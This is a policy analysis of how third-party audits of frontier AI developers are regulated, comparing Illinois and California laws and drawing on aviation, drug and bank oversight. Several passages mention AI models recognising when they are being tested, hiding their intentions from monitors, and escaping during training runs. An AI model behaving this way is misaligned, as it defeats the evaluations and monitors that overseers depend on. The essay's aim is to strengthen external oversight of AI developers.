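Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. The table compares its law, SB 315, with the two Californian ones, based on the texts in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

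| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Requires a yearly audit of each large developer | Lets the state designate expert verifiers | Requires auditors to register |
| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | The developer, if it wants one | The audited company |
| Who pays | The developer | The assessed company, at market rates | The audited company |
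| Guaranteed access | All materials reasonably necessary | None | None, but the report must list gaps |
| Who gets the report | The developer, then the state and public in redacted form | Not specified | The audited company |
| After a bad report | The state can sue over violations | Nothing automatic | Nothing automatic |

The Illinois law applies the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53. Auditors check whether a developer has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports, not whether the model is safe, so a developer that follows a weak framework could get a clean report. But they must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have any real power. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must explain material deviations, list everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts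 of interest.

The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises without taking notes or making copies. These limits make sense for secrets that could help a thief, but they also make it hard for the auditor to prove a finding that the developer later disputes.

State officials have less access to information than the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. Both offices can request access to the report, but the developer may still redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer has to describe and justify what it removed, but it decides, at least at first, what officials read about its failings.

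If the report is bad, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act does not stop the developer from releasing the model in the meantime, and it gives the state no power to reject an auditor or order a second audit. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety, but no office confirms this in advance.

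Neither of California's new laws requires frontier developers to be audited, and SB 813 expressly rules out such a requirement. From 2029, AB 1405 will bar unregistered auditors from selling audits that companies need to comply with state law. To register, an auditor submits its contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and its operating procedure. There is no exam, and the state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Auditors must assign people with the right skills, but an investigation starts only when somebody reports a violation. The worst penalty in AB 1405 itself is removal from the register, after the auditor has had a chance to fix the problem, although the agency can also refer the case to the Attorney General.

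The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports a state estimate that an earlier version of the register of auditors would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. The upper figure equals what the federal government spends on CAISI.

SB 813 is more selective about who can act as a verifier. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", covering their expertise, methods and independence, and procedures for suspending them. It must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each designated verifier then reports yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but not on what it found at any company. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited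 counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary.

Illinois should probably copy AB 1405's requirement that auditors state what they did not assess and where they lacked evidence or access. This lets readers tell a thorough audit from a hurried one, but the law guarantees the report only to the audited company.

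### When the audited company pays

An auditor who criticises a client may lose it. Let *V* be the profit that the auditor expects from the client in future years, *q* the added probability of losing the client after a critical report, *d* the probability that somebody exposes a false clean report, and *L* what the auditor would lose if that happened. Honesty pays only if

*dL* > *qV*

An auditor who expects to earn $1 million a year from a client for ten more years, and sees a 50 percent chance of losing that client, has an expected loss of $5 million. If the chance of exposure is 10 percent, exposure would have to cost the auditor more than $50 million to outweigh that loss. Many auditors care about more than money, especially at nonprofits, but an official can't tell from a report which kind of auditor wrote it.

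The Illinois law and SB 813 both forbid payment that depends on the result. This prevents a bonus for a clean report but does not change *qV*, because the developer can still hire a different auditor next year.

If the state assigned auditors and paid them from a pool that all developers funded, a developer could no longer replace an auditor that criticized it, and *q* would fall towards zero. Compulsory rotation reduces *V*, since an auditor with two years left has $2 million to lose instead of $10 million. Re-audits by a second team raise *d*, and legal liability for false reports raises *L*.

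Some of these remedies suit frontier AI better than others. Rotation is expensive when a new auditor needs months to learn a company's systems and only a few organisations could take over. A $50 million judgment would probably bankrupt a small nonprofit, so heavy liability might leave the work to big consulting firms that also sell other services to developers. State assignment avoids both problems. Illinois will already be billing large developers for the cost of administering the Act, and legislators could extend that charge to cover the audits.

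Rules about fees don't cover the prospect of a job with the audited company. An early version of AB 1405 barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law only forbids the people on an audit from seeking or accepting a job there while the audit is under way, so one of them could start negotiating a salary with the company days after signing the report. Because the field is small and developers pay well, that prospect may influence an auditor more than the fee.

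### Evidence from Gujarat

The best evidence on these remedies comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit by a private auditor, whom the plant chose and paid. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe the two-year experiment, in which they randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

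Under the new system, each plant got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Technicians revisited a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the old system reported that about 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, while repeat measurements showed that about 59 percent did. The auditors' false readings tended to fall just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and plants responded by cutting pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the improvement came from the payment and checking arrangements rather than the auditors' characters.

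The experiment changed assignment, payment and checking together, so it can't show how much each contributed. In Illinois, as in the old system that the experiment replaced, a company picks its auditor and pays it directly. But the Illinois reports will be at least partly public, and journalists and rival researchers will read them far more closely than anyone read reports on boilers in Surat, so it would be wrong to expect half of all AI audits to be false.

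AI audits may be harder to re-check than chimney emissions, which a technician can measure with a probe. Two competent people may disagree about whether a developer has "substantially complied" with its framework. Re-checks would work for the more concrete parts of an audit, such as how many alerts went unanswered or whether a safety test gives the same score when repeated.

### An industry body with a public supervisor

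Demis Hassabis has proposed an AI version of FINRA, which would differ from a system where each developer hires its own auditor. Stockbrokers in the United States have to join and fund FINRA, which writes rules for its members, sends its own examiners and can fine or expel those who misbehave. An AI developer in a similar body couldn't dismiss its examiner. But the members would pay for the body and probably influence its rules, and it might be strict with a newcomer while tolerating a bad practice that all the large developers shared.

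Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA depends on a public supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must approve its rules and can overturn its penalties. They add that federal courts have tied FINRA's legitimacy to this supervision. They also cite Better Markets, an advocacy group, which finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even under SEC supervision.

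This objection seems right, and it limits how far the model can reduce the need for public expertise. An agency that can overrule an industry body has to recognise when the body is wrong. That takes fewer specialists than writing every rule and examining every company, because the agency can concentrate on disputed decisions and a sample of the rest. But the agency still needs some specialists, or it would approve whatever the industry body decided.

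### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Developers began to admit outside examiners in 2026, before any law required it. In September, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. At the end of the month, both companies and other large developers signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) points out that nobody had settled who would fund these outsiders, how much they could see or whom they would report to.

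The case for having auditors work inside AI companies is strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that much of the risk depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and that models may recognise when they are being tested. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the events of July support the argument.

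Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for this work and that the two have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic's fee, but a harsh report could still damage the partnership, which is worth much more than the fee.

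METR looks more independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says METR's team has six people. He doubths that six people can audit a frontier developer, because he thinks they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He is probably right about a full audit, though six people with continuing access can do far more than the three who spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach.

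OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers all four evaluators good choices and thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the accord. But he argues that they fall short of Altman's promise because the evaluators don't get the same level of access as employees.

CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 paper on readable reasoning, believed the company had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, embedded evaluators learn much of what they know by talking with staff, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to talk with them. A voluntary agreement can give evaluators access to documents, but it doesn't legally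 protect employees who explain what the documents leave out.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic would like Congress to put outside evaluation into law. A draft bill it had shared privately with congressional offices leaked in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the outcome. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, such as a cyberattack that could cause over $1 billion in damage, would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model, and no other part of the government could stop it.

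The order against Claude Fable 5 helps explain why Anthropic wants a judge involved. But this design also makes the auditor's conflict of interest more serious. Under the Illinois law, a critical report might cost a developer $1 million, whereas under the draft it could take the company's main product off the market, so the developer has much more reason to prefer a lenient evaluator.

The draft would also override state rules on third-party audits, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. That could end the Illinois audits before the first one took place. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz rejects the bill because it would give up important state laws in exchange for little enforcement. He also quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who found it fairly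 reasonable but weaker on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the summer. Bullock preferred Anthropic's draft on auditors, because under it auditors would be employed continuously and have better access to information.

Anthropic has promised to revise its draft bill. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, as saying that states should keep an important role in standards for independent evaluators.

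### Telling a good auditor from a bad one

When an audit report finds no problems, an official can't easily tell whether the company was careful or the auditor did a poor job. At a hearing on AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that there were no objective standards for judging the quality of AI auditors, according to a summary on Citizen Portal. The Chamber represents businesses that would have to pay for audits, but its objection is reasonable.

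Professional licences help with only part of the work. Under AB 1405, accountants meet the independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. A good accountant can establish whether a company held the safety review it promised in its framework, but is less likely to know whether a monitor would catch a model that hides its intentions.

A state could test auditors by commissioning a set of records for an imaginary developer and planting ten violations in them, such as a training run that continued for six hours after an alert that should have stopped it. An auditor who finds 80 percent of such violations has a 97 percent chance of spotting at least six of the ten, while one who finds 30 percent has about a 5 percent chance. Officials would also have to count false alarms, or an auditor could pass by flagging everything. They would need specialists to build the exercise, perhaps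 on loan from CAISI, but marking it would be easy.

If two auditors examine the same company separately, a government can also use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many problems both missed. If one finds 12 real problems, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the first auditor found 60 percent of the second's problems. This suggests that the first auditor's 12 are about 60 percent of all the problems, for a total of about 20. Together the auditors found 16, so they missed about 4. The estimate is too low if both notice the same obvious faults and overlook the same subtle ones, which is likely when auditors train at the same few organisations. Still, officials who know little about AI can compare the two lists, with a specialist's help where it is unclear whether two entries describe the same problem.

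After an incident such as a breach, officials could also check the auditor's work, if the records survive, by looking up who last audited the developer and whether the report mentioned the weakness. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documentation behind their results for at least ten years. The Illinois law requires the developer to keep the unredacted report but does not require the auditor to keep its working papers.

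None of the three laws requires any of these checks. California could add them without new legislation. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write its criteria for SB 813 verifiers, and it could require applicants to complete an exercise with planted violations.

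## How aircraft and medicines regulators obtain expertise

Long before AI, governments had to regulate companies that knew more than they did. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees check much of a new design on its behalf. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses fees from drug companies to employ its own reviewers. Both agencies can keep a product off the market, a power that Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart lack. Even so, the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX airliner without fully understanding its flight-control software, and two of these aircraft crashed.

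### Employees who certify for the regulator

US law allows the FAA to authorise qualified private individuals to carry out the examinations, tests and inspections that a certificate requires. At Boeing, these people are employees called authorised representatives. Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to act for the FAA when they judge whether part of a design meets the rules. The agency chooses what to delegate and can keep any decision for itself.

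After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review how it had certified the aircraft's flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) notes that most aviation authorities delegate certification work because delegation gives them access to many experts. The reviewers did not think extensive delegation was unsafe in itself, provided the regulator stayed involved.

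By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). If a Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA found a problem with one of these plans, it could delay the company's most important product. In a Boeing survey that month, 39 percent of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

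### How MCAS became more powerful

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their size and position made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail. MCAS activated based on the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

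Boeing's first safety assessment made one sensor seem sufficient for MCAS because it assumed that pilots would react to an unwanted activation within about four seconds. On that assumption, Boeing classed this failure in normal flight as "major". Under the usual guidance, a major failure may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, while a catastrophic one may happen no more than about once in a billion hours and must never result from a single fault. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, MCAS would have needed a second sensor.

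Boeing already had evidence against that assumption. One of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in November 2012 and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in internal documents but never told the FAA, and no rule required it to.

MCAS was originally designed to move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed, in manoeuvres that are rare on airline flights. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also act repeatedly, so its movements could add up if the pilots didn't fully correct each one. An earlier version on a military tanker used at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation.

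On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, pilots flying the same aircraft had survived the fault after a colleague riding in the cockpit suggested cutting power to the stabilizer. On 10 March 2019, another false sensor reading led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

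### What the FAA was told

Boeing told the House committee that it had not hidden MCAS. It said its staff had repeatedly mentioned the software to the FAA by name, called it new and explained that it now worked at low speed. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, accept that Boeing disclosed MCAS but accuse the company of playing it down. The table draws on their report and on AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), which summarises the Transportation Department inspector general's investigation.

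| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | Staff plan to describe MCAS externally as an addition to an existing system, to avoid "greater certification and training impact" | The description, but not the reason for it |
| 30 March 2016 | Managers approve the stronger MCAS, and about three hours later a senior pilot asks the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The official who agreed did not know about the change |
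| 2016 | An authorised representative raises concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation | The representative did not tell the FAA |
| Flight testing | Pilots fly with the stronger MCAS | Flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers did not |
| November 2016 to January 2017 | Boeing submits its formal safety assessments | The FAA received them more than four years into a five-year process |

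The request of 30 March looks suspicious, but the House committee could not establish whether the pilot who made it knew about the redesign. It is easier to document that the FAA failed to use the information it had. FAA engineers write "issue papers" about features that need special attention, and they wrote 88 on the 737 MAX but none on MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through unconnected groups, and that Boeing had not updated some certification documents after the redesign. The reviewers thought an issue paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose.

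The FAA had intended to judge the crucial documents itself. In April 2015, it excluded the stabilizer's safety assessment from the work it delegated. When Boeing submitted the assessment in November 2016, the FAA accepted it and delegated final approval to Boeing's unit. In January 2017, it rejected a second assessment because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version. It certified the aircraft two months later.

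Staff shortages probably contributed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that too few FAA specialists had worked on the 737 MAX and that some engineers in the office overseeing Boeing had little experience with important parts of the aircraft. The FAA also had very few experts on how pilots interact with machines, the subject on which Boeing's classification of MCAS depended. But better staffing might not have been enough, since the House report describes FAA managers overruling their specialists, including on lightning protection for another Boeing aircraft.

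After the first crash, a draft FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had submitted but no breach of the rules. The House committee took this as evidence that the rules were defective. The international reviewers also warned that an aircraft can comply with every regulation and still be unsafe, because regulators can't foresee every way complex systems will interact.

### Delegation after the reform

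Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Several of its provisions correspond closely to the failures with MCAS. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each person who acts for it inside a company, and the company may not interfere with that person's work. Before the FAA delegates a decision about a critical system, it must check the assumptions about how pilots will respond.

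The Act kept delegation, and pressure on the employees doing the FAA's work remained a problem. In January 2024, a production fault rather than a design fault caused a panel to come off a 737 MAX in flight: Boeing had not refitted the bolts that held it. A month later, an expert group that the Act had created reported that Boeing's structure still left opportunities for retaliation against these employees.

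The FAA nevertheless renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years in 2025. That September, it let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. This is a sensible way to restore delegation, because officials can compare the aircraft they check with those Boeing checks.

The FAA has been slower to reform itself. The Department of Transportation's inspector general made 14 recommendations in 2021, and two were still open in June 2026. One was to update the rule for modified versions of older designs. The FAA had used that rule to certify the 737 MAX as a derivative of a 1967 aircraft. The other was to set procedures, including keeping written records of approvals, for the group whose official had agreed to remove MCAS from the manual.

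### Drug companies pay for their reviewers

The FDA judges drugs itself. A company has to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, and the agency's doctors, statisticians and chemists examine the evidence, often by re-running the company's analyses on individual patients' data. This takes many people, and by the 1980s the FDA did not have enough.

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge companies for reviews. In return, the FDA committed to deadlines, now ten months for most new drugs and six for urgent ones, counted from the end of a 60-day initial check. Congress's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office, reported in 2002 that the review staff had grown from about 1,300 to about 2,300. The median approval time for standard drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. Fees now cover about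 two-thirds of the cost of the FDA's work on human drugs, and the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million in fiscal year 2025.

A drug company that dislikes its FDA reviewer can't take its fees to another one, but an AI developer in Illinois will be able to replace its auditor. Drug companies do have influence as a group, because the fee programme expires every five years and the FDA negotiates the new terms with them before Congress votes. The current programme runs until September 2027, and officials who depend on its renewal may hesitate to upset the industry.

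The evidence against deadlines is stronger than the evidence against fees. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had roughly five times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. A hurried reviewer might well approve a drug that needs more study. However, FDA staff challenged the data, and withdrawals are so rare that reclassifying a few drugs can change the estimate considerably.

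In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated that faster reviews also saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by giving patients earlier access to drugs, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most 56,000. For AI, the harm from faster reviews could easily exceed the benefit, because a dangerous model might harm many people who never chose to use it.

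The consequence of missing a review deadline may matter more than the deadline's length. A drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, even if an overworked reviewer is late. Under the proposed American AI Security Act, a developer could release its model if the agency missed the deadline.

### Outside advisers who vote in public

When a drug is difficult to evaluate, the FDA can convene an advisory committee of outside specialists. Its members question the company and the FDA's reviewers, usually in public, and vote on whether the evidence is good enough. They must disclose their financial interests, but the FDA may allow someone with a conflict to take part if it needs that person's expertise.

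The FDA doesn't have to follow its advisory committees' votes. According to Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), the agency disagreed with 22 percent of committee recommendations between 2008 and 2015, and in three-quarters of those cases its decision was more restrictive. In the best-known disagreement, however, the FDA was less restrictive than its committee. In November 2020, no committee member was willing to accept a single favourable trial as the main evidence that the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab worked. The FDA approved the drug the following June, and three members resigned.

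The committee did not stop the approval, but the public could see that the agency had gone against its advisers. FAA managers could overrule their engineers without the public seeing it. But the FDA has been consulting advisory committees less often. Daval and colleagues (2023) found that committees considered 55 percent of newly approved drugs in 2010 but only 6 percent in 2021.

### Banks that measured their own risk

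Bank supervisors tried something closer to delegation in the Basel II accord of 2004. A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money so that it can absorb losses, and the accord let large banks calculate the amount with their own risk models if a supervisor approved them. If a bank had to hold 8 percent of its risk-weighted loans, it would hold €4 million against €100 million of loans if its model gave them a risk weight of 50 percent, but only €2.4 million at 30 percent, so it had a reason to prefer an optimistic model. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Behn, Haselmann and Vig found that German banks' models predicted lower default rates than those estimated for loans under the standard formula, but the loans the models covered defaulted more often. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that their lending staff knew about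 the risk. Supervisors had approved the models but could not reliably tell when the estimates were too low. In 2017, the Basel Committee responded with a limit that supervisors can apply without understanding the models. A bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5 percent of what the standard formula gives.

### Where AI is different

AI regulators have no settled test comparable to a controlled drug trial, in which researchers compare patients given the drug with patients given a placebo. Unlike a drug, an AI model can also suspect that it is being tested, as GPT-6 Astra often did. A regulator with as much money as the FDA would still have to decide what to measure first.

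AI products also change much faster than aircraft or drugs. Boeing applied for certification of the 737 MAX in June 2012 and received it in March 2017, and a drug stays chemically the same after approval. By contrast, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the UK's testers had published results for GPT-6.2 Astra by 1 December. A ten-month review of the first model would still have been under way when the second was ready.

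Aircraft regulators can also learn from a long record of accidents and faults. Bloomberg counted at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which ground equipment or birds had damaged the kind of sensor MCAS relied on, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Engineers can estimate failure rates from such records. AI developers have disclosed only a handful of serious incidents, most of them in 2026. If a developer completes 300 training runs without a model escaping, a regulator can be fairly confident only that escapes happen in fewer than 1 run in 100, provided the next model behaves like the earlier ones.

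Copying the FAA's practice of delegating to company employees would be risky for AI. Delegation works best when the employees apply an established test and officials can repeat a sample of the tests. An AI company's employees would have to choose the test as well as apply it, so they would be making most of the regulator's decision.

### What carries over

The 737 MAX shows how a late change can invalidate an early assessment. An AI developer might test a model that can only answer questions, then let it run programs, use the internet or work for ten hours instead of ten minutes. Each change would give the model more power to act, as Boeing's late change did for MCAS. A regulator could list such changes in advance and require a new assessment before any of them takes effect.

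The rule for modified aircraft gave Boeing a reason to describe a new feature as an addition to an old one, and the "similarly safe" provision in Europe's code of practice gives AI developers the same reason. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended assessing every change for its effect on the whole aircraft. For AI, that would mean testing the new model together with its tools and safeguards, even if the developer considers the change minor.

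A regulator also needs someone responsible for combining its information. FAA flight-test staff knew that MCAS had changed, but the engineers who needed to know did not, so asking Boeing for more documents might not have helped. An AI agency could make one technical official responsible for each major model, including its incident reports, test results and design changes. The official would need the authority to delay a decision when documents conflict.

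Employees who review safety inside a company need to be able to contact the regulator directly. International reviewers wanted Boeing's representatives to be able to talk to FAA engineers without fear of punishment. OpenAI's proposed safety cases include a dissent report by an employee from another team. If the law required that employee to send the report to the regulator and OpenAI's managers at the same time, the managers could still disagree with it but could not keep it inside the company.

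An AI regulator could copy the FDA's compulsory fees, which would let it hire its own reviewers. If developers released 40 major versions a year and paid $4.3 million for each, the fees would bring in $172 million, about 17 times the federal funding of CAISI, the American testing centre. That would pay for several hundred specialists, if the agency could find them. Congress would also have to let the agency delay a model's release until its review was finished, because otherwise developers could ignore the review.
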